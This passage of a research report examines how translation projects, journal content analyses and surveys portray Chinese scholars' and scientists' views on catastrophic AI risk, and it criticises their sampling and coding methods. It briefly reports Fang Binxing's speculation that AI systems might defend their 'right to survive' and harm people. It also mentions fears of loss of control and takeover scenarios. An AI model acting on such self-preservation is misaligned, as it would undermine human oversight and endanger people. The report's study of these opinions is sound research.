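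Other people sometimes introduce Concordia's work in broader terms than Concordia does. In May 2024, Ng and Tse discussed AI safety in China on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Its introduction describes China's government and AI community as "well-aware of the risks AI poses" and busy dealing with them. "The risks" could mean anything from fake videos to human extinction. The edition Concordia published five days later credits only "a small but influential group", rather than the whole community, with the agreement on red lines.

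### A search for concern

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, explain their procedure in more detail than most compilers do. They first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and took further search terms from the results, including 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They prioritized government officials, senior faculty at top universities, experts at leading AI companies and people likely to advise policymakers. They used existing English translations where they could, and Durgin translated the remaining statements.

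They also state that they focused on statements acknowledging extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They did not try to describe the debate over how likely or plausible those risks are. Their searches would probably have found a scholar's long rebuttal of existential risk, since it would contain the keywords, but they would have left it out of the results.

Nobody can calculate from Wasil and Durgin's collection what share of Chinese experts fear an AI catastrophe. A search like theirs could produce the same page of alarming quotations whether 5 percent or 60 percent did. They call their approach subjective and "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive".

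Even so, they write that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" have expressed concern about existential risks. The word "influential" reflects their search, which gave priority to senior people. "Minority" is plausible, but they did not count the scholars who lack this concern, so it can only be an impression, not a finding about numbers.

The Chinese part of their paper contains seven quotations on safety. Three come from one national standard on generative AI, and two of those concern illegal or politically unacceptable content. The other four come from scientists. Fang Binxing, a specialist in network security, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people to do so, which would be a disaster for humanity. Zeng Yi wondered why a superintelligence should be kind to people if people aren't kind to other forms of life. Zeng also directs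 a centre for AI ethics and could perhaps count as a policy scholar, but the other scientists could not.

Wasil and Durgin preferred existing translations, so their selection also partly reflects what earlier translators found interesting enough to translate. Advocates draw on the same material. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). As the title indicates, it collects encouraging signals. Its references include official Chinese proposals and a Hong Kong newspaper's story about an expert who warned of existential risks.

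### Three vocal scientists

Karson Elmgren's essay in Logogram covers fewer people but draws on much more of what each has said. Elmgren chose Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they were among the most vocal Chinese scientists on AI safety but had received less Western attention than some others. They also represent different parts of the field. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and teaches at Peking University, Zhou runs the Shanghai laboratory, and Zhang is at Tsinghua.

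Elmgren followed Huang over ten years and found a mixture of views. In 2015 Huang argued that machines could surpass the human brain and hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it might be a devil. In 2023 Huang supported a six-month pause in developing the largest models. In a 2025 interview, Huang said that the answer to the risks was to build better defences, not to slow the technology. An editor could use real statements to present Huang as an optimist, a supporter of a pause or an opponent of slowing down.

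Elmgren also compares what the scientists say with what their institutions do. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but BAAI has produced little safety research. Zhou argues that safety and capability should rise at the same rate, and the Shanghai laboratory does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities. An institute's research budget is better evidence of its director's priorities than a speech is.

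A 2022 speech by Zhang Bo shows how an excerpt can be mistaken for a warning of catastrophe. Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control". Zhang was talking about how hard it was to control the neural networks of the time, and the dangers Zhang had in mind included deepfakes and algorithmic bias. Zhang dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Elmgren also notes that Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, and so has some commercial reason to stress such problems.

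Elmgren also assesses the quality of the arguments. Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI with six others, in which "consciousness" sometimes seems to mean the ability to learn efficiently and sometimes the ability to evade human control. Elmgren finds other passages closer to rambling than to a research plan. Someone classifying papers could correctly mark this one as expressing concern about AGI and still learn little about how carefully its authors had thought through the danger.

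Sheehan's quotation of Gao on the "catastrophic" default result also comes from this paper. Wasil and Durgin quote the same sentence and attribute it to scientists at Peking University. Someone who added up the three accounts could count one paper as three independent warnings.

### How editors and readers choose

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, publishes translated Chinese documents in a series called Interpret: China. For an April 2024 set on AI risk, CSIS asked Arcesati and Creemers to comment on four texts: the article on ChatGPT by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science and technology, and the official account of a State Council meeting. CSIS did not explain why it chose these four. They cover an academic debate, a state think tank and the government, so they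 give some idea of the range of people who write about AI in China.

The dangers in these texts are mostly political and economic. Huang and Yao expect AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots", and fear that Western countries will use it to manipulate Chinese public opinion. They also discuss leaks of government data, unemployment and crime. Neither mentions human extinction or machines escaping control. Concordia's spring 2024 edition, which included Gao's warning of extinction, came out six weeks later.

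Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister, appears in both collections. CSIS translated Wu's remarks on the merging of human and computer intelligence, which Wu expected to bring a new industrial revolution. Concordia reported Wu's speech at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where Wu stressed that AI must remain under human control. Depending on which collection they read, readers would remember Wu as an enthusiast for AI or as an official concerned with safety.

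Jeffrey Ding describes ChinAI as a "sometimes" weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. In some issues, Ding lists several recent texts and asks readers to choose one to translate. Readers chose CAICT's new round of safety tests this way, and Ding followed up with a translation from CAICT's November 2025 report in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Voting makes the selection depend less on Ding's taste and more on the tastes of people who subscribe to an English-language newsletter about Chinese AI. They can still choose only from texts that Ding has already found.

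| Project | What it selects for | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, newsletter | News about AI safety, including views that rank catastrophe low | Regulators, companies, scientists and some senior scholars |
| *The State of AI Safety in China*, expert views in the 2024 edition | Notable statements on frontier AI risks | Eleven named people, mostly scientists and executives |
| Wasil and Durgin | Statements that acknowledge extreme risks or security threats | Officials, a standards body and senior scientists |
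| Logogram | Frequent comment on AI safety and little Western coverage | Three leading computer scientists |
| Arcesati and Creemers, for Interpret: China | Documents on AI that CSIS chose by no stated rule | Officials, a state think tank and two academic authors |
| ChinAI | Texts that interest Ding and, in some issues, win a readers' vote | Any Chinese writer on AI |

### What influential people say at home

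People who want to predict Chinese policy want to know what officials are hearing and from whom, so they may not need a representative sample. Elmgren justifies the essay this way, arguing that leading thinkers' comments offer clues to what may happen in Chinese policy and technology. Gao gave a presentation on AI to Xi and other top leaders in 2018, so an article by Gao in a party newspaper may matter more than the average opinion of several hundred lecturers. A survey of those lecturers would also have missed that warnings had moved from scientific conferences into party venues, a change Concordia noticed.

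Many of the statements were for Chinese audiences. Most of Elmgren's sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches at events in China that nobody promoted in English. Elmgren therefore thinks the three scientists are unlikely to be speaking about safety mainly to impress foreigners, though their public statements need careful interpretation for other reasons.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, doubts that the people in these collections have so much influence. Lee accepts that China has a community concerned with frontier risks, but this community appears to have far less institutional authority than the security agencies, which want control over information, and the industrial ministries, which want rapid adoption of AI. Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by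 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security and the danger that hostile forces would use fake video and automated accounts to cause unrest.

Lee ranks institutions but does not measure how far a scholar's argument spreads through them. For instance, Lee acknowledges that the internet regulator included loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats in its latest governance framework. Scholars with no authority of their own may have helped put them there, though Lee does not trace where the wording came from.

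The defence also has a gap that more translation wouldn't fill. Most of these projects look for influential people who have spoken about AI safety, so they can't show what most influential people think. An analyst could get closer by first listing influential people, such as everyone who has briefed the Politburo on AI, and then reading everything each has published. Such a list would be short. Concordia's publications identify two people who have briefed top leaders, Gao in 2018 and Zheng in 2025, and both have warned about extinction or loss of control. That is suggestive, but Concordia may have mentioned the briefings because these two had given warnings. Both are also computer scientists, so an analyst would need a different list to learn about policy scholars, perhaps the members of the government's expert committees on AI.

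## What do content analyses of journals and media find?

A researcher doing a content analysis sets a rule for collecting texts and then classifies every text that meets it. This includes articles by unworried scholars, so the researcher can calculate what share of the texts express concern about catastrophic risk. Translation projects cannot provide that share because newsletter editors pick statements they think are worth translating.

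Researchers have used content analysis to study Chinese journal articles about AI ethics and military AI, and Chinese media coverage of Western essays about superintelligence. They have found plenty of concern about privacy, unreliable weapons and wars that escalate by accident. They have not estimated what share of policy scholars fear an AI catastrophe, mainly because they were asking other questions.

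### From search to count

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) examines which AI ethics problems Chinese academics discuss most. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, described the procedure clearly enough for someone else to repeat it. Zhu searched the CNKI database for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics") in articles from 2011 to 2020, keeping only journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, a list of leading journals. The search returned 328 results, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu excluded 55 whose titles, abstracts and keywords showed that they weren't academic work on AI ethics, and another 11 after reading them in full, which left 262 articles.

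Zhu then read the articles line by line, marked the passages that raised an ethical issue, and sorted these marked passages, or codes, into categories. There were 745 issue codes in all. These were the five largest categories:

| Category | Codes | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Intrusions on personal data, including AI surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Price discrimination by algorithms, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
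| Agency | 88 | AI as a moral agent, AGI, the "singularity" at which machines outstrip people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Who is to blame when, for example, a driverless car crashes |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, arms races, propaganda by hostile powers |

The analysis has no category for catastrophe. A warning of human extinction would probably have gone under agency, which also covers the question of whether a person can marry an AI. A warning that AI might start a war would have gone under security. Treating all 88 agency codes as fears of catastrophe would therefore overcount those fears, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the missing category that nobody was worried.

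The agency category also includes both scholars who insisted that people must remain at the centre of ethics and scholars who questioned that principle. Among the latter, Zhu cites Song Bing, who argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism don't put humans at the centre of morality, and that Chinese people are therefore less fearful of AI as a moral agent.

The result also depends on the denominator. The 88 agency codes are 12 percent of all issue codes, but if each came from a different article, 34 percent of the articles raised the subject.

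Zhu points out that the search may have missed scholars who write about the "governance" (治理) of AI instead of its "ethics" (伦理). This is a serious gap for this report because many policy scholars would use "governance". The contents of CNKI also change. The same search returned 328 results in January and March 2021, 332 in July, and many more by January 2022. A CNKI employee explained that some journals submit their articles late.

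Careful content analysts also have two people code the same texts independently, to check that the categories mean the same thing to different readers. Simple agreement can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 articles "catastrophic" but have only five of those in common. They also agree that 85 articles don't belong in the category, so they agree on 90 percent of the articles. But if each had handed out ten labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

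(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. Zhu does not report a second coder, and neither do most of the other researchers in this section.

Zhu's sample of 262 articles still represents policy scholars better than most collections of translated statements do. Only seven of the articles had an author from the hard sciences. But the sample ends in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

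### Loss of control as a category

No content analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to focus mainly on AGI, extinction or loss of control in Chinese writing. The closest is a University of Helsinki master's thesis that includes loss of control in a longer list of ethical issues.

Jiang (2025), in *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, followed Zhu's general approach but used a larger sample and a language model to code the articles. Jiang compared 844 Chinese articles from 2015 to 2024, 705 of them in the social sciences, with 598 articles by researchers in the European Union. Jiang gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each article and a list of topics, and had it code each topic as discussed or not discussed.

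Two of the 13 ethical issues on the list relate to catastrophic risk. Jiang defines "uncontrollability" (不可控性) as unpredictable or uncontrollable behaviour that "transcends human understanding or control". "Severe harms" (严重危害) covers significant physical, psychological and social damage, and lethal autonomous weapons are given as an example. Jiang found that the Chinese articles emphasised uncontrollability, while European interest in it was fading. Chinese scientists discussed severe harms more often in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019.

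Both definitions include much that isn't catastrophic. A loan algorithm whose refusals bank staff can't explain counts as a system beyond human understanding, and a chatbot that worsens one user's depression counts as causing psychological harm. A yes means only that the paper discusses the topic, so a scholar who argued that AI will never escape human control would get the same yes as one who feared that it soon will.

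Jiang's search found 2,181 Chinese social science articles, too many to compare fairly with the European ones. For the years with many articles, Jiang kept only the 30 percent that CNKI's software ranked as most relevant.

To check the model, Jiang coded 78 of the Chinese and European papers by hand and calculated F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's yes answers that were right with the share of relevant papers it found. A perfect score is 1, and Jiang treated anything above 0.65 as good. The model scored above that level in 73 percent of the combinations of topic and group. But Jiang lists Chinese social science articles from 2020 to 2024 as the worst group, with an average score of 0.38. Most policy scholars would fall in this group. Jiang hand-coded ten of its 568 articles, which make up two thirds of the Chinese sample.

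Jiang then tried to correct the model's answers. For each topic in each group, Jiang calculated how often the model had matched the hand coding and multiplied every answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) by that share. Any result of 0.5 or more counted as a yes. For a given topic and group, this correction either changes nothing or turns every yes into a no. If the model was right 60 percent of the time, each yes becomes 0.6 and stays a yes, but if it was right 40 percent of the time, each yes becomes 0.4 and the topic disappears from the group. A no always stays at 0. The model could therefore have greatly overcounted uncontrollability without the correction having any effect.

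Jiang's question to the model did not require the topic to be central to the paper, and Jiang acknowledges that this wording probably produced many false positives. The thesis is decent evidence that uncontrollable AI, in a broad sense, is an ordinary subject in Chinese writing on AI ethics, but it is poor evidence for any particular percentage.

### Defence experts

Most of the other content analyses concern military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) tests the belief that China cares less about AI risk than the United States does. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), kept hearing this from Americans in government and business, but told Lawfare that nobody had given a satisfying reason for it, so Bresnick spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts write for one another.

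Bresnick searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with a term such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After removing irrelevant results, Bresnick read 130 articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI. Affiliates of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

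Many of these experts distrusted the technology, writing that AI could not tell soldiers from civilians, that nobody could explain its recommendations, and that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs. Some feared that an unreliable or uncontrollable system could start or escalate a war. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that new military technologies could damage strategic stability, which exists when nuclear powers see no advantage in striking first. They also worried that AI-enabled equipment would reach terrorists. Even so, they generally wanted China to develop these systems, because they thought the systems offered its best chance of winning a future war.

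Bresnick lists examples of the experts' doubts about whether AI can be trusted. Eight concern explainability and two concern controllability. One of those two is that people may be unable to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society. That comes close to loss of control in the catastrophic sense, but because the list gives only examples, it can't show how many of the 59 articles included this concern.

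The 59 articles are also a selected group, because Bresnick chose them for discussing problems. Suppose 35 of them, and none of the other 71, warned about strategic stability. That would be 59 percent of the selected articles but 27 percent of all 130.

When coding the articles, Bresnick treated a recommendation as evidence that the author saw a weakness, because authors who criticise the PLA openly may damage their careers. An author who called for better military data, for example, would count as considering the existing data inadequate. This rule picks up concerns that authors express indirectly, but it may also pick up authors who make recommendations only because such articles usually end with them.

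In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Jinghan Zeng (2025) found much less caution in similar literature. Zeng collected the 140 CNKI articles from 1988 to 2022 that had both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. They total more than 800,000 characters and were written mainly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng read the articles and used software to count words. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined.

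The authors admired American progress, feared that China would fall further behind, and overwhelmingly urged it to move quickly. Jinghan Zeng quotes Li Hao and Du Yanbo as rare dissenters who warned that introducing AI too hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Li and Du worried that AI would make the army less effective, not that it would cause a catastrophe.

The search terms probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. An article titled "Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Stability" would match Bresnick's search but not Jinghan Zeng's, because the word "military" isn't in the title. An author who writes about deterrence is also more likely to discuss nuclear danger than one who writes about "intelligent military training". Chinese defence experts might seem anxious about escalation in Bresnick's sample and impatient for more AI in Jinghan Zeng's,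 but both impressions would partly reflect the CNKI search terms.

In Bresnick's published keyword list, the Chinese term beside "nuclear weapons" is 威慑, which means "deterrence". If Bresnick searched with that term, some articles on nuclear weapons and machine learning may be missing. The effect would be limited, because Bresnick also searched for "weapon" (武器) together with "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" (核武器) contains that word.

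Jinghan Zeng did not sort the articles by type of risk, so the study can't show how many authors worried about any particular danger. Zeng describes AI as an existential threat in the conclusion, but the source is an American newspaper's report of a public warning by AI experts, not any of the 140 Chinese articles.

An earlier CSET study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, covered 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These writers expected AI to improve the detection and destruction of targets, but also to undermine strategic stability. Most often they argued that it could lead to miscalculation or escalation, or weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Many of their fears concerned American systems, whose capabilities they tended to overestimate. They thought these systems might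 overwhelm China's air defences or leave it too little time to respond to an attack.

Of the categories in these military studies, escalation is the most likely to include catastrophic risk. Escalation caused by an AI error could range from a brief exchange of fire at sea to a nuclear war that kills on a vast scale. A coder would need to know which outcome an author had in mind, and many authors may not specify.

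The earlier CSET study sorted arguments by how AI would affect military capabilities and strategic stability. The fear that a superintelligence would turn on humanity fits neither category, so it would not appear in the results however many authors wrote about it. To show that this fear is rare, researchers would have to look for it and count how often it appears.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, did look for missing subjects. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, they read over 100 articles in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers. The articles date from January 2024 to July 2025, the most recent in any of the military studies. Most were about using AI to improve logistics or "kill chains", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The articles' writers acknowledged problems such as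 scarce data, officers who don't understand AI, and cyberattacks. But Wang and colleagues found that they paid little attention to several dangers that Western writers routinely discuss: the spread of weapons of mass destruction, "uncontrolled AI agency", political instability and escalation.

Their finding on escalation seems to contradict both CSET studies. The choice of journals is a simpler explanation than a loss of interest among PLA authors, though that is possible too. An officer writing about how to speed up a kill chain has little reason to discuss nuclear stability, whereas Bresnick searched specifically for that subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing subjects may be blind spots. PLA officers may also discuss them in restricted papers, which an analysis of open sources can't include.

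*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews more than 370 articles from the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. The risks it reports are malfunctions, biased data, ethical dilemmas and manipulation by an enemy. All of these could kill people in battle, but the list does not include people losing control of AI altogether.

Adding these samples together would be a mistake because some articles may be in more than one. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), for instance, covers 52 articles from October 2017 to December 2020, years that the earlier CSET study and Jinghan Zeng's also cover. Officers and weapons engineers wrote a large share of this literature, and their views are weak evidence of what professors of law or ethics think about AI.

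### Chinese coverage of Western essays

In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, analysed 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years:

- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project.
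- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that countries may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, describes the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

The fellow found that 85 percent of the 61 sources, or about 52, were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. A neutral summary isn't agreement. A business reporter can accurately describe a company's profit forecast without believing it, and an editor may publish a prediction of doom because it attracts readers. The other nine or so sources took a position, but the fellow does not report how many were for and how many against, so anywhere from zero to about nine could have endorsed an essay.

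The fellow also describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, a judgement based on reading the articles. The 85 percent figure does not establish it. The most striking example is from a user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car already going over a cliff. That user was clearly alarmed, but is only one person.

The fellow estimates that "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay had more than a million people each read about them. About 20 articles covered each of these two, compared with 13 for "Situational Awareness" and six for "Superintelligence Strategy". The fellow thinks the increase over time suggests growing Chinese interest in transformative AI. But "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared only about a month before "AI 2027" and received less than a third as many articles. An essay's form and its author's fame may matter more than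 its date, and Amodei runs one of the world's leading AI companies.

The sample includes only sources that wrote about at least one of the essays, so it can't show how many Chinese outlets ignored them or how much space the essays received compared with, say, news about chips.

### What the Chinese versions leave out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent among sources discussing "AI 2027" and 18 percent among those discussing "The Adolescence of Technology". Part of this gap may arise because "AI 2027" is a story about a race between the two countries and is hard to summarise without mentioning their rivalry, while Amodei covers many dangers that a writer can describe without naming China.

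Other changes were clearly deliberate. AI Frontiers gives several examples:

- Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.
- A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".
- The account 硅星GenAI wrote in general terms about people misusing AI to seize power, where Amodei had written explicitly about the Chinese government.
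- AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, published a timeline of "AI 2027" without any of the events involving China.

The fellow thinks contributors and editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the original essays are still freely accessible in China. Some may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

Anyone can find these omissions by comparing the translation with the English original. But a Chinese professor's journal article usually has no earlier public version to compare it with, so a content analyst can't tell whether the professor left out a passage on catastrophic risk or never thought of writing one.

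The cuts also indicate which subjects Chinese editors considered sensitive in this case. They removed criticism of the party and passages that presented China as an adversary, but many kept the warnings about losing control of AI. Wall Street News, for example, cut only that one paragraph from Amodei's essay. So a Chinese outlet can evidently publish warnings about dangerous AI when they come from an American and don't blame China. A Chinese scholar's warning that China's own AI programme might cause a catastrophe would differ in both respects.

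AI Frontiers cites an earlier, smaller study, published on the online forum LessWrong, of how Chinese media covered "AI 2027". It examined nine items, mainly from the first few days after the forecast came out in April 2025, and found the same pattern of omissions. The version of AI Era's article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news sites, had a timeline with no reference to China. Personal blogs and smaller video channels were more willing to discuss the race between the US and China.

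Some writers treated the forecast as a serious projection, while others called it alarmist or "semi-science fiction". On Zhihu, many people objected to its portrayal of China as the villain. That objection is not evidence that they thought superintelligence was safe.

"AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" was one of the most faithful summaries of the forecast. It included the US–China race, the theft of an American AI model and even Taiwan. The "science fiction" label may have expressed disbelief or made those subjects safer to discuss. A coder deciding whether the summary dismisses the forecast would have to guess.

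### Journalists, bloggers and policy scholars

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an earlier content analysis, most people who posted about AI ethics on WeChat came from academia, the media or industry, while most who did so on Zhihu were members of the general public. Some of the WeChat articles in the 2026 sample may therefore be by academics, but the fellow's figures do not separate them from articles by journalists. The fellow mentions one state-backed think tank, which discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". The rest of the coverage came largely from technology and financial outlets, WeChat accounts and Zhihu users.

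Journalists also write for different reasons than policy scholars. AI Era summarized Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, for readers who wanted to know what a famous American executive had predicted. A policy scholar writing for a journal has months to decide whether the prediction is right and what the government should do about it. The resulting article is evidence of a considered opinion, while AI Era's summary shows what Chinese readers can learn about AI risk.

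The fellow argues that such coverage could still affect policy, because Sheehan's research shows Chinese academics and journalists absorbing foreign debates and feeding them into regulation. The fellow also expects Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues, at least those who follow technology, to know the main Western arguments already. Both ideas are plausible, but a count of news articles can't show whether people who know these arguments accept them. A law professor in Shanghai who read AI Era's summary might have decided that Amodei is right, that he is exaggerating, or that the danger is real but less urgent than unemployment.

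## What have surveys of Chinese respondents found?

English-language searches of the web, preprint archives and news sites up to December 2026 found no published survey of Chinese policy scholars' views on catastrophic AI risk, though one may exist in Chinese. The available surveys sampled computer scientists, students or the general public. Some respondents were probably policy scholars, but the surveys don't report their answers separately.

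A survey of policy scholars could capture the views of those who have never published on loss of control, which journal studies miss. Researchers could also ask separate questions that scholars rarely answer in print: how likely a catastrophe is, when it might happen and how it compares with problems such as unemployment.

Outside China, researchers have put such questions to people who work on policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of American local officials in 2022 and 2023. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers questioned experts on European AI governance in successive rounds. Looking two decades ahead, 36 percent of the experts expected AI's effects on society to be transformative and 18 percent expected its risks to be extreme. The researchers had to know who had replied to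 check who had taken part twice, and a Chinese scholar might answer less frankly if the researchers could identify them.

### Strong AI in 2021

The nearest substitute is a survey by Zeng Yi, one of the scientists who have warned about superintelligence, and Kang Sun, a colleague at Zeng's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. They published the results in 2023 in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, but collected the answers between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

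The researchers posted a 13-question form online, shared it on WeChat, and received 1,032 valid responses. Four scientific bodies also helped them invite 63 prominent experts. About 29 percent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 percent worked in other natural sciences, and 38 percent had other occupations. Only 5.33 percent, or about 55 people, were scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

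Zeng and Sun defined "strong AI" as human-level AI and superintelligence taken together. When they asked whether strong AI poses existential risks to humans, 68.41 percent of respondents said yes. The share was 72.13 percent among the prominent experts, and people outside AI were more likely to say yes than those in the field.

Respondents who said that strong AI poses an existential risk did not necessarily expect a disaster. In the same survey, 77 percent said that strong AI should be developed, and about 69 percent said that it could coexist harmoniously with humans. If nearly everyone answered the questions on risk and development, at least 45 percent of respondents must have said that strong AI both poses an existential risk and should be developed. Many of them presumably thought the risk was real but manageable, or small, but the survey included no question about its probability.

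Zeng and Sun also let respondents describe the risks of strong AI in their own words. The most common worry was that people would be unable to control it, and some respondents mentioned the destruction of humanity. Others wrote about unemployment and the gap between rich and poor.

The recruitment method probably attracted people interested in the subject. Someone who thinks strong AI is a fantasy has little reason to fill in a form about it, and people who received the link through WeChat may have shared the sender's views. Nobody can tell how strong these effects were, because Zeng and Sun could not know how many people saw the form and ignored it.

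The 55 scholars in the humanities and social sciences are the group most like policy scholars, but they could include historians and linguists as well as specialists in law or international relations. They were the least enthusiastic about strong AI, with 63.64 percent, or about 35 people, saying it should be developed. Even if Zeng and Sun had drawn those 55 at random from all such scholars in China, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

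### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng's centre quickly put an anonymous questionnaire online, and 566 people in China had answered by 4 April. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) gives the results:

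| Response to the proposed pause | Share |
|---|---|
| Support it for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Support a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% |
| Do not support it | 30.57% |
| Do not believe it would be effective | 29.51% |

The survey is useful mainly as evidence that opinions varied widely. Respondents in the humanities and social sciences were more supportive of a pause than those in AI and computer science, but respondents within each field also disagreed.

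The centre also asked whether every large AI model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework, and 90.81 percent of respondents said yes. Among people working on large models, the group most opposed to a pause, 81 percent agreed. It was easy to agree because the question left open what the framework would require. An analyst could portray Chinese opinion on AI risk as divided by citing the first question, or as united by citing this one.

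The published analysis also contains at least one careless figure. It attributes an opinion about competition between nations to 0.15 percent of the 566 participants, which would be less than one person.

The respondents probably followed AI closely, since 92 percent already knew about giant models and the survey went online while the letter was in the news. Some may have been policy scholars, but anyone with the link could take part. Their answers also reflect opinion at the time about GPT-4, and AI companies have long since released more capable models.

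### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li (2024) describe the most detailed of these surveys in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* They questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited respondents through Treehole, a pair of online platforms open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). They collected WeChat IDs and checked IP addresses to keep out bots and repeat entries.

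Seven of their nine questions produced answers on a scale from agreement to disagreement:

| Subject | Agree or worried | Disagree or not worried | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
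| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| Worry about AI's effects on the student's own life | 31.2% | 49.1% | 20.1% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

The article's executive summary is missing digits from some figures, so the body is the better source for them. The summary puts support for government regulation at 31 percent instead of 85.31 percent, and the share who think safe development requires US–China cooperation at 7 percent instead of 60.7 percent.

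The finding that 80 percent expect more good than harm is consistent with international polls. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 78 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. More recently, Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cited figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index of more than 85 percent for China and less than 45 percent for the United States. These polls aren't all independent, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compiles its public opinion chapter from existing surveys, including those by Ipsos and the accounting firm KPMG.

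In the KPMG survey, 69 percent of respondents in China saw more benefit than risk in AI. This does not show that few people there fear a catastrophe, although a blog post quoting *New York Times* coverage of the survey is titled *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make the country richer can believe that the benefits outweigh the risks and still think there is a 5 percent chance of disaster. Zeng and Sun's respondents combined hope and fear in this way. Asterisk also suggests that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

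### Last on one list and third on another

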